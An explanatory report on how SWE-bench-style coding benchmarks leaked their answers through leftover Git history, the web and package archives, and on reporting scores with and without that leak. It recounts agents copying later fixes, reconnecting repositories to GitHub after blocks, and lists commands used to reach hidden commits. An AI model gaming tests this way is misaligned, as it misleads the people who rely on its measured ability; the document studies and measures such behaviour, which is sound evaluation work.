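# Reporting coding-benchmark scores with and without exploitable shortcuts

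## How a coding benchmark can give away its own answers

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. The best-known benchmarks for coding agents (language models that open files, run commands and edit code over many steps) use bugs that developers have already fixed in real open-source projects. The agent has to fix each bug again, but the original fix still exists in the project's records and on the web, so an agent that finds it can copy it and pass. A benchmark score may therefore reflect both the agent's ability to fix bugs and its ability to find existing fixes. Some papers therefore report two scores for the same model, one with a known shortcut left open and one with it closed.

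### From a bug fix to a test

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the format that most of these benchmarks still follow. The team collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They kept requests that the project's maintainers had merged, or accepted, that resolved an issue (a user's bug report or feature request), and that also changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after applying the fix and kept only the candidates in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

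For each task, the model receives the text of the issue and a snapshot of the code from just before the fix. It does not see the tests, according to OpenAI's account of the format. The model works through a harness, the software that gives it tools, runs its commands and controls what it can access. When the agent finishes, the harness applies its change to the snapshot and runs the tests that failed before the real fix and passed after it, along with older tests (a median of 51 per task) that check whether the change broke anything else. The task counts as resolved only if all of them pass. Leaderboards and model announcements report the resolve rate, which is the percentage of tasks an agent resolves. In 2023, Claude 2, the best model in the original paper, resolved 4.8% of tasks even when it was given the files that needed editing.

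The benchmarks grade only the finished code, so a model can pass by copying the fix a developer wrote years ago. A copied fix probably passes more reliably than a new one, since the tests came with the developer's fix. Getting the score without doing the intended work is called reward hacking, and on these benchmarks it mostly means retrieving the known fix.

Nearly all the scores discussed below come from three offshoots of SWE-bench. According to SWE-bench's own page, SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of the original tasks that human annotators checked for clear descriptions and fair tests. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks in nine programming languages, including Java, Go and Rust. *SWE-Trail* (2026) describes SWE-bench Pro as a set of longer tasks whose fixes typically span several files; its public version has 731 tasks.

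### Why an old snapshot still contains the future

Nearly all of these projects record their changes with a program called Git. Git saves each change as a commit, which contains the state of the files, a message explaining the change, and a pointer to the previous commit. Labels make commits easy to find. A branch is a label that moves to each new commit as work continues, while a tag stays on one commit, usually a released version.

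Suppose a small calendar program has three commits. Commit A creates the program. Commit B adds leap years but mistakenly leaves out 29 February. Commit C adds the missing day, and the developers release the result as version 1.1. Someone later turns this bug into a benchmark task by downloading the whole repository (the files plus the stored commits) and resetting it to commit B. The bug is back in the files, and the test for 29 February fails. But commit C is still on the disk, because a reset changes the visible files and moves one branch label back to B without deleting any commits. The tag for version 1.1 still points to C, so an agent can retrieve that version, or list every labelled commit and find one with a message about the missing day. Removing the tag isn't enough, because a commit without a label stays in storage until Git clears it out, and ordinary tools can find it.

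SWE-bench's images had this flaw. An image is a packaged copy of a computer's files and software from which the harness starts each test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, took the images apart to shrink them and explained in a post that the official scripts downloaded the full project, reset it to the old commit and removed the link to GitHub. Removing the link keeps the agent from fetching new commits through it, but the image still contains every commit up to the day of the download. In one image for Django, a web framework that accounts for 37% of the original tasks, the stored history took up 291 of the top layer's 330 megabytes. The post's author warned that a sophisticated model might reach the later history through tags or unlabelled commits, but called this "unlikely to be a problem currently". About two months later, somebody found models doing it.

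The flaw survived for so long in such a widely used benchmark partly because the models of 2023 were run without a command line. A retrieval program picked out some files and pasted them into the prompt, so the models could not reach the history on the disk. Later agents had a command line and could read it. Jimenez and colleagues did consider cheating, but only from memory. They compared tasks from before 2023 with later ones and found little difference for most models (Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the earlier tasks and 4.23% of the later ones). They concluded that models were unlikely to cheat by reproducing a newer version of the code.

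### The discovery of September 2025

On 3 September 2025, a researcher at Meta opened issue #465 on SWE-bench's GitHub page to report that agents working on SWE-bench Verified could read later commits left in a repository's history. The researcher attached trajectories, the full logs of an agent's steps on one task, that showed agents doing this. In one, Claude 4 Sonnet was working on a bug in version 5.2.4 of pytest, a testing tool for Python. The agent searched the history across all branches, learned that a later version had fixed the bug, and decided to apply the same fix. Reading later commits in this way is a form of reward hacking called Git hacking.

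Members of the SWE-bench team replied that it was a bug. They had believed their code for removing the later history was sufficient, and were now replacing the images. They also thought that only a tiny fraction of runs had used the loophole, but the evidence for this was thin at the time, since they had made only a quick preliminary search and had no automatic way to check existing trajectories. The behaviour seemed to occur only in recent models, and one maintainer suggested that the models might have picked it up in training. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) later observed this in a 9-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on repositories that still contained the later commits, with a reward whenever the tests passed. The share of attempts that tried to access later history rose from about 5% at training step 10 to 99% by step 200.

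*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain's audit for the coding company Cursor, identifies two pull requests that made the repair: #471, which removed the later history from the images, and #533, a further cleanup in early 2026.

In a check published on 19 November, SWE-bench (2025) tried to estimate how much the old scores owed to copying. A team member compared every submission to the Verified leaderboard with the developers' own fixes, ignoring comments and extra files. Excluding one outlier caused by a faulty upload, submissions matched the original fix exactly on 6.7% of tasks on average, and none did so on more than 13%. The team said it would query any future submission above 20%. This rules out wholesale pasting, but exact matching is a poor measure of subtler copying. Two people who correct the same one-line mistake will often write the same line, so some matches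 are innocent, and the check misses an agent that reads the fix and renames a variable.

Nor did the repair reach everything. Images are files that people download and keep, and Cursor's copies, Jain notes, predated the fix. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, from July 2026, *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026)

In one published log, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the later fix for a Django bug in the repository's history and copied it, including the explanatory comments.

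Related benchmarks had the same flaw. The model developer Poolside found it when a model in training gained about 20% on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend, reaching roughly 64%, but gained on no other benchmark. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin trace the jump to later commits in the images. They also report the same weakness in Multi-SWE-bench and, through leftover tags, in SWE-bench Multilingual. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) found more than tags in the Multilingual images they used, because the build code had cleaned the history of only the Python projects.

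To measure how much the leak affected scores, Zheng and colleagues then ran eight models on the 300 Multilingual tasks before and after removing the later commits, with the internet blocked. No model scored higher after the cleanup. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 percentage points (24 tasks), Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0, and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0 (six tasks). Each model was run only once per condition, so chance could explain Qwen's loss, but it is a less likely explanation for Claude's.

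*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 57.45% to 50.58%, while GPT-5.4's fell by only 3.32 points, although GPT-5.4 had opened the fixing commit more often (on 5.33% of tasks, against 4.67% for Opus). How often an agent looks at the answer is therefore a poor guide to how many points it gains by looking. The agent may open the fix for a bug it could have solved anyway, or read the same code with a different command.

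### Other routes to the same fix

Cleaning the Git history still leaves the web as a way to find the fix. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) calls web search and Git history "two routes to the same destination" and warns that blocking either one alone is not enough. On the web, an agent can open the merged pull request or download a fresh copy of the project. In Cursor's audit, agents did this much more often than they searched the history. One agent found a page that mirrored SWE-bench, including the hidden tests and the fix.

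Package archives are a less obvious source of answers. Python developers publish each release of their software to a public registry for others to install, and a release made after the fix contains the fix. Adams and colleagues show an agent trying and failing to download a packaged release of astropy, an astronomy library, to read the file it was supposed to repair. They also saw agents search web archives and other code-hosting sites after losing access to GitHub. Blocking the whole internet would prevent this, but some tasks need it to install software or run their own tests.

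It can be hard to tell whether a given search is cheating. Developers look through a project's history all the time, and a bug report that mentions an earlier bug gives them a reason to. In its post, Epoch AI therefore favoured keeping the earlier history and removing only what came after the fix. Other teams replace the entire history with a single commit, which is simpler to get right but takes away a legitimate tool.

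The last way a benchmark can give away its answers is through the model's memory. Developers train models on large amounts of public code, so a model may have seen the fix before the test. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), models that saw only the issue text named the file with the bug up to 76% of the time, compared with at most 53% for projects outside SWE-bench. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025) found models six times better at locating the edited files on Verified tasks than on comparison tasks. But a model can know how a famous project is organized without knowing the fix. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tested more directly for knowledge of the fix. Human experts showed a model each issue piece by piece, without giving it access to the code, and noted when it produced details they had not yet shown it. Every model tested gave clear signs of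 prior exposure on more than 65% of Verified tasks, and on more than 18% it could recall the fix or the tests.

A model can copy answers during the test or remember them from training, and these problems need different remedies. A harness can limit copying by deleting commits and blocking websites, but it cannot remove anything from a trained model, so remembered answers may still raise the score on a perfectly sealed test.

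### Which score to print

This report uses three terms for scores. A leak-open score comes from a run in which a known shortcut was available, whether or not the agent used it. A leak-closed score comes from a run in which the harness blocked that shortcut. Papers often call this score "hack-free", although other shortcuts may remain. A hacks-as-failures score is a leak-open score recalculated so that every attempt a human or machine reviewer judges to involve hacking counts as a failure.

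A small audit in *Arctic-SWE* shows how much scores can differ with and without shortcuts. A 27-billion-parameter model passed 50% of the time when it had no access to the repository history or the network. With access to both, it passed 39 of 60 attempts, or 65%. In 19 of those 39 passes, the model used a shortcut: 17 took the fix from the history and 7 fetched code from the network, so five did both. Counting the 19 as failures leaves 20 passes out of 60, or 33%. This is well below the 50% score without access, probably because the model could have solved some of the bugs whose fixes it copied. Sixty attempts is a small sample, but a report could honestly give this model's score as 65%, 50% or 33%, depending on how it handled shortcuts.

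Scores from before the repair are leak-open, unless the evaluator had closed the history independently, as Epoch AI does according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Leak-open scores cannot be compared directly with newer leak-closed scores, and the leak is only one of the differences. Epoch substantially upgraded its set-up in February 2026, and according to its *SWE-bench Verified* overview, it counts 484 of the 500 tasks. *Arctic-SWE* counts 483, and dropped nine tasks because their tests need internet access, which its harness blocks. If a model scored 70% in 2025 and its successor scores 70% now, the successor may be better, but nobody can tell by how much from the two scores alone.

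An author with a new model can report the leak-open score, which is comparable to scores in the older literature, or the leak-closed score, which is closer to what the benchmark was meant to measure. Reporting both, as the SWE-Lego project does for its coding models, requires a second set of runs but lets readers see the difference for that model on that harness. Readers can't estimate the missing score in older papers by subtracting a fixed amount, because cleaning the history alone lowered the scores of the models named above by anywhere from 2 to 8 points.

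## SWE-Lego: two scores for the same model

In January 2026, four months after the leak in SWE-bench Verified became public, *SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues) reported two scores for each coding model the team had trained. Most of the team works at Huawei, and the paper is mainly about a lightweight way to train such models. The team trained two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B (8 and 32 billion parameters), and two of Huawei's internal Pangu models to imitate about 18,000 trajectories in which a much larger model had worked on programming tasks. Both scores appear in the table that compares the results with those of other teams.

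### Why the team ran its models twice

Many of the rival scores in that table came from papers written before the repair, so those models may have had an advantage that a new model tested only on repaired images would lack. The team therefore reported both results, "for fair comparisons with prior methods", in what it calls the A/B format. A is the leak-open score, from the older images, and B is the leak-closed score, from the latest images available at the time. The table lists the same harness for both, the open-source program OpenHands.

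The team also tested its models with test-time scaling, which uses more computing power on each task. In this setup, labeled TTS@16, the model makes 16 separate attempts, and a second model, called a verifier, estimates the chance that each one succeeded. The attempt with the highest estimate becomes the answer.

| Model and method | A (leak-open) | B (leak-closed) | Gap in points | Gap in tasks |
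|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-8B, one attempt | 44.4% | 42.2% | 2.2 | 11 |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-8B, TTS@16 | 53.4% | 49.6% | 3.8 | 19 |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B, one attempt | 57.6% | 52.6% | 5.0 | 25 |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B, TTS@16 | 60.4% | 58.8% | 1.6 | 8 |
| SWE-Lego-Pangu-7B, one attempt | 42.4% | 40.4% | 2.0 | 10 |
| SWE-Lego-Pangu-32B, one attempt | 49.6% | 48.0% | 1.6 | 8 |

For the Pangu models with TTS@16, the authors give only B (46.6% and 52.6%).

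Each pair lists the leak-open score first, so a reader who takes the first number as the result gets the higher one. *SWE-Lego* gives the leak-closed scores, 42.2% and 52.6%, as its headline results in the abstract, on the project page and on the 8B model's card.

Running on the old images raised the finished model's score by five points, more than two refinements of the training procedure did together. SWE-Lego credits those refinements, skipping the steps that led to error messages and moving from easy tasks to hard ones, with a combined gain of 3.8 points for the 32B model (from 48.8% to 52.6%).

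### What the pair leaves out

Tao and colleagues describe A as the result "with" Git hacking, which means only that the agents were able to hack. They print one example of an agent finding the fix in the commit history, but they don't give the number of runs in which this happened. Without that number, nobody can calculate a hacks-as-failures score for these models. The gap of 25 tasks could come from about 25 copied fixes or from many more, since a model may copy fixes for bugs that it could have solved unaided, as probably happened in the *Arctic-SWE* audit.

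B is best read as the score with most of the Git route to the fix closed, which is narrower than SWE-Lego's term "hack-free" suggests. The new images don't close off the web or the package registries. Removing the later commits may not fully close the Git route either. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* points out that when a bug is a regression (something that used to work and then broke), an older commit may already contain the answer. B was probably also measured too early to benefit from the second cleanup of the SWE-bench images, which Cursor's audit dates to early 2026.

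The models' training also affects what the gap means. Before recording the trajectories that the models would imitate, the team cleaned the commit histories of the practice repositories. For real bugs, it removed every commit dated after the bug report. For synthetic bugs, which it had planted in working code, it deleted the whole history, because the correct version was older than the bug and would have survived the removal of later commits.

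The SWE-Lego models thus had little or no chance to learn from their teacher how to copy a fix from the later history. They may still have learned to look through the history, since the earlier commits of the real projects remained and reading them is ordinary practice. On the old benchmark images, the same habit could lead them to the fix. A model trained on uncleaned repositories might have learned to look for the fix on purpose, as the 9-billion-parameter model in *Arctic-SWE* did, and the gap between its two scores could be much larger.

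Tao and colleagues also write that their B scores beat most open models even though the rivals' results are "generally inflated" by Git hacking. They can't know that those results are generally inflated. The old images gave the models the opportunity to find the answer, but that doesn't prove they used it, and some models in the table were weak (SWE-Gym-32B, for example, resolved 20.6% of tasks). On the project page, they write more carefully that earlier scores "could be inflated".

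### Whether 25 tasks could be luck

Language models choose their output partly at random, so the same model on the same images will solve a somewhat different set of tasks each time. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* counts a drop after the cleanup as evidence that the agent benefited from the leak only if the drop exceeds this variation. The expected variation depends on how many runs each score is based on.

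The SWE-Lego scores look like single runs. One task out of 500 is worth 0.2 points, so the score of a single run, written with one decimal, always ends in an even digit. Averages over several runs would end in an odd digit about half the time. All 14 scores that the authors print for their four models end in an even digit, which would happen by luck about once in 16,000 tries if they were averages. (Each score could also be the best or the middle one of several runs.)

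The 32B model solved 288 tasks on the old images and 263 on the new ones. The simplest calculation treats these as two independent samples of 500. If p is the share of tasks solved, the variance of each score is p(1 − p)/500, and the standard error of the difference is the square root of the two variances added together:

√(0.576 × 0.424 / 500 + 0.526 × 0.474 / 500) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed gap, from about −1 to +11 points. That range includes zero, so on this calculation the gap could be due to chance.

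But both runs used the same 500 tasks, and the calculation ignores that. Much of the uncertainty in a benchmark score comes from which tasks happen to be in the benchmark, and here they didn't change. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, sets aside every task that had the same outcome in both runs. Let b be the number of tasks that the model solved only on the old images, and c the number that it solved only on the new ones. For the 32B model, b − c = 25, and the test statistic is

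25 / √(b + c).

The difference is significant at the 5% level if this statistic exceeds 1.96, which requires b + c to be at most about 162, or 32% of the benchmark. If 60 tasks passed only on the old images and 35 only on the new ones, 95 tasks would have changed outcome and the statistic would be 2.56, making luck an unlikely explanation. If the numbers were 95 and 70, the gap would still be 25 tasks, but 165 would have changed outcome and the statistic would be 1.95, just below the threshold.

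The published totals don't show which of these cases is closer to the truth. That takes a list of which tasks passed in each run. Outsiders with enough hardware could produce one, since the team has released the Qwen-based models and its test scripts.

Results from other agents give a rough idea of how many task outcomes might differ between the SWE-Lego runs. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compares successive versions of coding agents on 250 SWE-bench tasks and reports the share of tasks whose outcome changed. In eight of its pairs, the share ranged from 12% to 28%, below the limit of 32%. Running GPT-5 mini with a new version of its harness changed 20.4% of outcomes. Two Devstral models, whose scores of about 53% are close to SWE-Lego's, differed on 24.8% of tasks. At that rate, the SWE-Lego runs would differ on 124 tasks, and the statistic would be about 2.2.

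So the old images probably raised the 32B model's score, but by how much is very uncertain. With 124 changed outcomes, the 95% interval for the gap would run from less than one point to more than nine.

The evidence for the 8B model is much weaker. Its gap of 11 tasks would be statistically significant only if no more than 31 outcomes changed, about 6% of the benchmark, and all eight of those pairs had far more changes than that. The two Pangu gaps are even smaller. All four models scored higher on the old images with one attempt, but that would happen about one time in 16 even if the leak had no effect.

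Test-time scaling narrows the gap for the 32B model from 25 tasks to 8 and widens it for the 8B model from 11 to 19. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. The larger one, 3.4 points, is the difference between two gaps that each have a standard error of about three points if the runs are treated as independent. If the changes are real, there are plausible explanations for both. Sixteen attempts give an agent more chances to come across the fix, which should widen the gap, but also more chances to solve the bug honestly, which makes the fix less useful and should narrow the gap.

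The choice of score also affects how useful the verifier appears. TTS@16 adds 2.8 points (14 tasks) to the 32B model's result on the old images and 6.2 points (31 tasks) on the new ones. Reporting only A would therefore show less than half the benefit that reporting only B would.

### Which open model comes first

Tao and colleagues write in their abstract that their models reach state-of-the-art performance among open-source models of comparable size. Their table supports this for the 8B model on either score, since the best rival of similar size, Klear-Agent-8B-SFT, has 39.0%. For the 32B model, whether the claim holds depends on which score is used. The table below gives the strongest open 32B models from their comparison, with the scores they list.

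| Model | One attempt | With test-time scaling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B, A | 57.6% | 60.4% (16 attempts) |
| CWM-32B | 53.9% | none listed |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B, B | 52.6% | 58.8% (16 attempts) |
| SWE-Mirror-LM-32B | 52.2% | none listed |
| DeepSWE-32B-Preview | 42.2% | 59.0% (16 attempts) |

On A, SWE-Lego ranks first with both one attempt and 16. On B, it ranks below CWM-32B with one attempt and below DeepSWE-32B-Preview with 16. (DeepSWE-32B-Preview is an open-weight model from 2025, unrelated to the 2026 benchmark called DeepSWE.) The paper gives only one score for each rival model, so readers have to decide which of SWE-Lego's two scores to compare with it.

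DeepSWE-32B-Preview was published in July 2025, two months before the leak became public, so its scores are presumably leak-open. The matching SWE-Lego score is then A, which puts SWE-Lego ahead with 16 attempts, 60.4% to 59.0%. With B, SWE-Lego trails by one task, but only DeepSWE-32B-Preview would have had the chance to read the fix. Even a comparison of two leak-open scores may favour one model, because it may have used the leak more. SWE-Lego's lead of seven tasks could also easily be due to chance.

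Meta's CWM-32B is harder to compare. *CWM* (2025) came out in the weeks after the discovery, so it is unclear from the date alone whether the runs used old or repaired images. If they used old ones, SWE-Lego leads by 3.7 points, and if they used repaired ones, it trails by 1.3. The two scores also come from different harnesses. The 53.9% is an average over four runs in Meta's own harness, although the SWE-Lego table lists it under Agentless. CWM scored lower in the other harnesses its developers tried, including OpenHands, which SWE-Lego used. A direct comparison within OpenHands might therefore favour SWE-Lego even on B. With test-time scaling, however, Meta's team reports 65.8%, which is higher than either SWE-Lego score and missing from the SWE-Lego table.

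Differences of one or two points between harnesses are common. The model OpenSWE-32B, from *daVinci-Env* (2026), scores 59.8% in the OpenHands harness and 62.4% in SWE-Agent. That 2.6-point difference is twice CWM's lead over SWE-Lego's leak-closed score. *LAGO* (2026) compares a wider range of set-ups and reports that published results for the same model run from 25% to 62%, depending on the harness and on how much text the model may keep in view. Its team concluded that scores from different papers are not comparable, and reran the competing harnesses itself.

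Some strong rivals are missing from the SWE-Lego table. A month later, *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) listed five open models of about the same size from other teams, with one-attempt scores above 52.6%: SWE-Swiss-32B (58.0%), SWE-Compressor (57.6%), daVinci-Dev-32B (56.1%), Seed-OSS-36B (56.0%) and FrogBoss-32B (54.6%). With these and CWM added, SWE-Lego ties with SWE-Compressor for second on A and ranks seventh on B.

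Some of those results may have appeared too late for the SWE-Lego paper to include, but FrogBoss's did not. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) lists an official leaderboard entry for FrogBoss dated 10 November 2025, with a score of 53.6%. That is a point lower than the figure in the SWE-Master table, but still between SWE-Lego's A and B. The SWE-Lego paper also cites the paper that introduced FrogBoss, for a different purpose.

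The claim that the 32B model is state of the art is therefore not secure. On B, the score in the abstract, SWE-Lego trails one model in the paper's table and at least one more that was already on the leaderboard. It leads both on A, but the authors consider A inflated. The body of the paper makes the more modest claim that the hack-free results surpass "most" open models, and this holds. With one attempt, B is higher than the scores of nine of the ten open 32B models from other teams in the table. The leak can't explain those leads, since it could only have helped the other models. The training method also looks good on both scores. SWE-Lego learned only by imitation, while CWM also went through reinforcement learning. Among the imitation-only models of this size in the table, SWE-Lego comes first, though on B it leads SWE-Mirror-LM-32B by just two tasks.

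### What later papers copied

Song and colleagues took the scores of other teams' models from the original papers, reasoning that each model should appear in the configuration its developers intended. For SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B, they copied the two B scores, 52.6% and 58.8%. The SWE-Master table omits the A scores and has no column showing which scores are leak-open and which are leak-closed. In it, DeepSWE-32B-Preview with 16 attempts scores 59.0%, just above SWE-Lego at 58.8%, and readers can't tell from the table that SWE-Lego scored 60.4% on the older images.

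Other teams did the same over the following months. In March, *daVinci-Env* included only 52.6%. *SWE-TRACE* (2026), from April, lists 52.6% and 58.8%, and *SWE-MeM* (2026), from June, lists 42.2% and 52.6%. Such tables also contain small copying errors. For instance, *SWE-MeM* lists DeepSWE-32B-Preview at 43.2%, while the others list it at 42.2%.

Copying B was reasonable because it is the score in the SWE-Lego abstract and the better estimate of what the model can do without help. But B is a fair baseline for a newer model only if that model also ran with the history closed. In OpenHands, the harness that SWE-Lego used, OpenSWE-32B scored 59.8%, which is 7.2 points above SWE-Lego's B but only 2.2 points above its A. The right margin depends on which images *daVinci-Env* used, and a table with one number per model doesn't show which images were used.

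The effect is even larger in the SWE-Master table. The version of SWE-Master-32B trained only by imitation, as SWE-Lego was, resolves 57.8% of tasks, which is 26 tasks more than SWE-Lego's B score and one more than its A score. B is probably the closer match, because Song and colleagues blocked `git log` and `git show`, two Git commands that agents use to read the history. They describe this block earlier in the paper, but the table doesn't mention it.

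## SWE-Master and the Qwen models: when access to the answer changes little

SWE-Lego's 32B model scored five points higher on the old images, but other models have gained nothing from access to the Git history. Song and colleagues found no gain when they tested SWE-Master, their open 32-billion-parameter coding model, on SWE-bench Verified, first with two Git commands blocked and then with Git allowed.

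### SWE-Master with and without Git

When the agent types `git log` or `git show`, the harness blocks the command and replies that it is not allowed and that the agent should use something else. The SWE-bench repair instead deleted the later commits and left the earlier history for agents to read. Blocking the commands takes away the legitimate history too, and leaves any later commits on the disk, where other commands can reach them. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) lists several that agents have tried, including `git diff` against another branch and `git cat-file`, which prints Git's stored objects.

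| SWE-Master-32B | Git commands blocked | Git commands allowed | Runs identified as hacking | Share of those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by imitation only | 57.8% | 57.0% | 51 | 56.8% |
| With reinforcement learning added | 61.4% | 58.4% | 28 | 57.1% |

Both versions did slightly worse with Git allowed, by 4 tasks and 15 tasks. Song and colleagues think the model is bad at hacking. They kept Git blocked throughout training, so the model never practised copying fixes, and they conclude that its attempts at copying them work less well than ordinary debugging.

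Their totals don't quite show this. For the imitation-only version, 29 of the 51 hacking runs passed (56.9%), as did 256 of the other 449 (57.0%). But agents probably don't choose at random when to look for the answer. Gui found that attempts were concentrated on the hardest tasks, and if SWE-Master also looks mainly when it is stuck, it might have passed far fewer of those 51 tasks without looking. The run with Git blocked can be used to check this. If about 29 of the same 51 tasks passed there too, the commands made no difference.

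The 15-task drop after reinforcement learning may be due to chance. By McNemar's test, it would be significant only if 58 or fewer tasks had changed outcome. That is under 12% of the benchmark, a smaller share than changed in any of the eight pairs of agents from *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*. If the drop is real, clumsy hacking is one possible cause. Another is that reading a long history uses up steps and context that the agent needs for the repair.

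It is also unclear whether the agents had an answer to find. Song and colleagues published their test in February 2026, five months after the leak became public, and they don't say whether the images still held the later commits. They describe the agents as trying to retrieve fixes from the network, although `git log` and `git show` normally read only what is on the disk. If the images had already been repaired, the score with Git allowed is not a leak-open score for the Git history, and one would expect a gap near zero.

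### Four Qwen models in three conditions

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, published in June 2026, provides a more informative test. It ran four of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, five times per task and without internet access. It used the images as released, then the same images with added instructions to consult the Git history, and finally images with the later history removed.

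| Model | As released | With Git instructions | Later history removed | Released minus removed | Instructed minus removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.75% | 64.51% | 43.39% | 14.36 | 21.12 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 51.40% | 66.81% | 49.68% | 1.72 | 17.13 |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 46.70% | 48.91% | 45.22% | 1.48 | 3.69 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 47.44% | 55.51% | 47.68% | −0.24 | 7.83 |

The added instructions tell the agent to read a file's history before editing it, and to search the history of all branches for every symbol named in the bug report. They never mention a fix, and a careful colleague might give the same advice, but on the released images it leads the agent to commits made after the version it is asked to fix.

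This condition separates a model's ability to exploit the leak from its tendency to do so. With its ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5 27B scored no higher on the leaky images than on the cleaned ones, but when told to read the history, it scored almost eight points higher on the leaky images. For Qwen3.6 27B, the same instruction increased the difference from less than two points to 17. Both models could use the leaked history quite well but mostly didn't with the ordinary prompt, so testing with that prompt alone would have made them seem unable to exploit it. Qwen3.6 35B-A3B gained little even with the instructions, which suggests that it is poor at either finding the fix or following that part of the prompt.

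However, the 17 points are not purely the effect of the leak. The authors didn't try the instructions on the cleaned images, so the effect of reading only the earlier, legitimate history is unknown. They also report the gains from the instructions, 17.13 points for Qwen3.6 27B and 21.12 for Qwen3-Coder Next, relative to scores on the cleaned images. Relative to scores on the released images, where only the prompt changed, the gains are 15.41 and 6.76 points.

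Gaps of one or two points might seem too small to take seriously, since the published 95% intervals are about 1.6 points either side of each score. But those intervals treat every attempt as an independent draw, although all the conditions used the same tasks. The study's other figures allow a better estimate. If a model solves a task with probability p, a second attempt raises its chance of at least one success by p(1 − p), which is also the variance of a single attempt. On the released images, Qwen3.6 27B solved 51.40% of tasks with one attempt and 58.49% with two, so the average variance is 0.0709 and the standard error of a five-run score is

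√(0.0709 / (5 × 731)) ≈ 0.0044, or 0.44 points.

If the scores on the cleaned images vary about as much, the 95% interval for this model's gap is roughly 0.5 to 2.9 points, so the leak probably helped it a little. For Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, the same calculation gives an interval from just above zero to 2.9 points. For Qwen3.5 27B, the gap is well within the noise.

### The exception among the four

Qwen3-Coder Next's score fell by the equivalent of 105 tasks when the later history was removed. The model had the highest score of the four on the released images and the lowest on the cleaned ones.

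This is surprising because its developers had worked hard to prevent hacking. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), they removed the branches, tags and links to GitHub from the repositories used for reinforcement learning. As the model improved, it got around this, for example by reconnecting the repository to GitHub or downloading a new copy. Agents need the network to install software, so the developers couldn't switch it off. Instead, they blocked any command that combined a link to the repository with a tool for fetching files. They then inspected trajectories by hand and concluded that hacking had effectively disappeared.

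That conclusion applies to the training environment, where the known routes were closed. The SWE-bench Pro images left a different route open because the fix was already on the disk, and the model used it without needing to download anything. Stopping a model from succeeding at a shortcut in training evidently doesn't guarantee that it will avoid the shortcut elsewhere.

The developers removed the later history for every model they tested, including rival models, so their scores avoid the problem. They report 42.7% on SWE-bench Pro with the SWE-Agent harness and 38.7% with Mini-SWE-Agent, a smaller harness. The first score is close to the 43.39% that the other team measured on cleaned images with a different harness.

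The leak also distorted a comparison between harnesses. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, which is mainly about a new harness, lists Qwen3-Coder Next's published score as 44.3% and counts its 57.75% with the new harness as an improvement. On cleaned images, the same harness scores about a point below the published figure. The apparent 13-point improvement came from the leaked history, but without the test on cleaned images it would have been credited to the harness.

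### MiMo-V2-Flash and clean-only reporting

Other developers publish only the score with the leak closed. In January 2026, Xiaomi's team described MiMo-V2-Flash, an open-weight model with 309 billion parameters. They had found the same flaw in the SWE-bench images, so they switched to the newest images for evaluation and cleaned their own training images in the same way. They say they checked repeatedly and found no reward hacking by the finished model.

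A single clean score is harder to misread than a pair, but it doesn't show what the model would do if the answer were available. It also helps only if readers know which tests were clean. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a model for scientific work, mentions altering the SWE-bench Pro images so that agents couldn't get the answer from Git logs. Its description of SWE-bench Multilingual mentions no such change, although Zheng and colleagues had found the same leak there two months earlier.

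Xiaomi's team did run one experiment on leaky images, with a different model. They used reinforcement learning on uncleaned repositories to train Qwen3-32B, the model that SWE-Lego's 32B version started from. They tracked its hacking attempts during training by counting phrases such as `git log --all` in its trajectories. They report that the model tended to earn its rewards by looking at future commits, much as the smaller model in *Arctic-SWE* did.

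A count of phrases measures what the agent typed, which may differ from what it found. The count also depends on which commands the researchers consider suspicious. Gui classes `git log --all` as honest work because developers use it routinely and it doesn't directly target later commits, even if it turns some up. Xiaomi's team could therefore call a trajectory a hack when Gui would call it normal debugging.

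A clean check on one model also does not mean that its successors are clean. Gui caught MiMo-v2.6-flash, a later model in the series, and other models searching for answers on some of the hard tasks.

### Three reasons for a small gap

The gap between a leak-open and a leak-closed score depends on how often the agent looks for the fix, how often looking leads to a pass, and how many of those passes it needed help for. Roughly,

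gap ≈ a × f × (1 − s),

where a is the share of runs in which the agent goes after the fix, f is the share of those runs in which it finds the fix and passes, and s is the share of those passes that it would have achieved anyway. The gap is small if a or f is close to zero, or if s is close to one. (The formula leaves out the time that searching wastes and the honest uses of later history, so a measured gap can also be negative.)

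For Qwen3.5 27B, a is close to zero. The study attributes only 0.01 points of its score on the released images to the leak. It also tested 13 proprietary models and, for six of them, found no passing run in which the agent had opened the fixing commit with `git show`. All six had gaps of 1.12 points or less.

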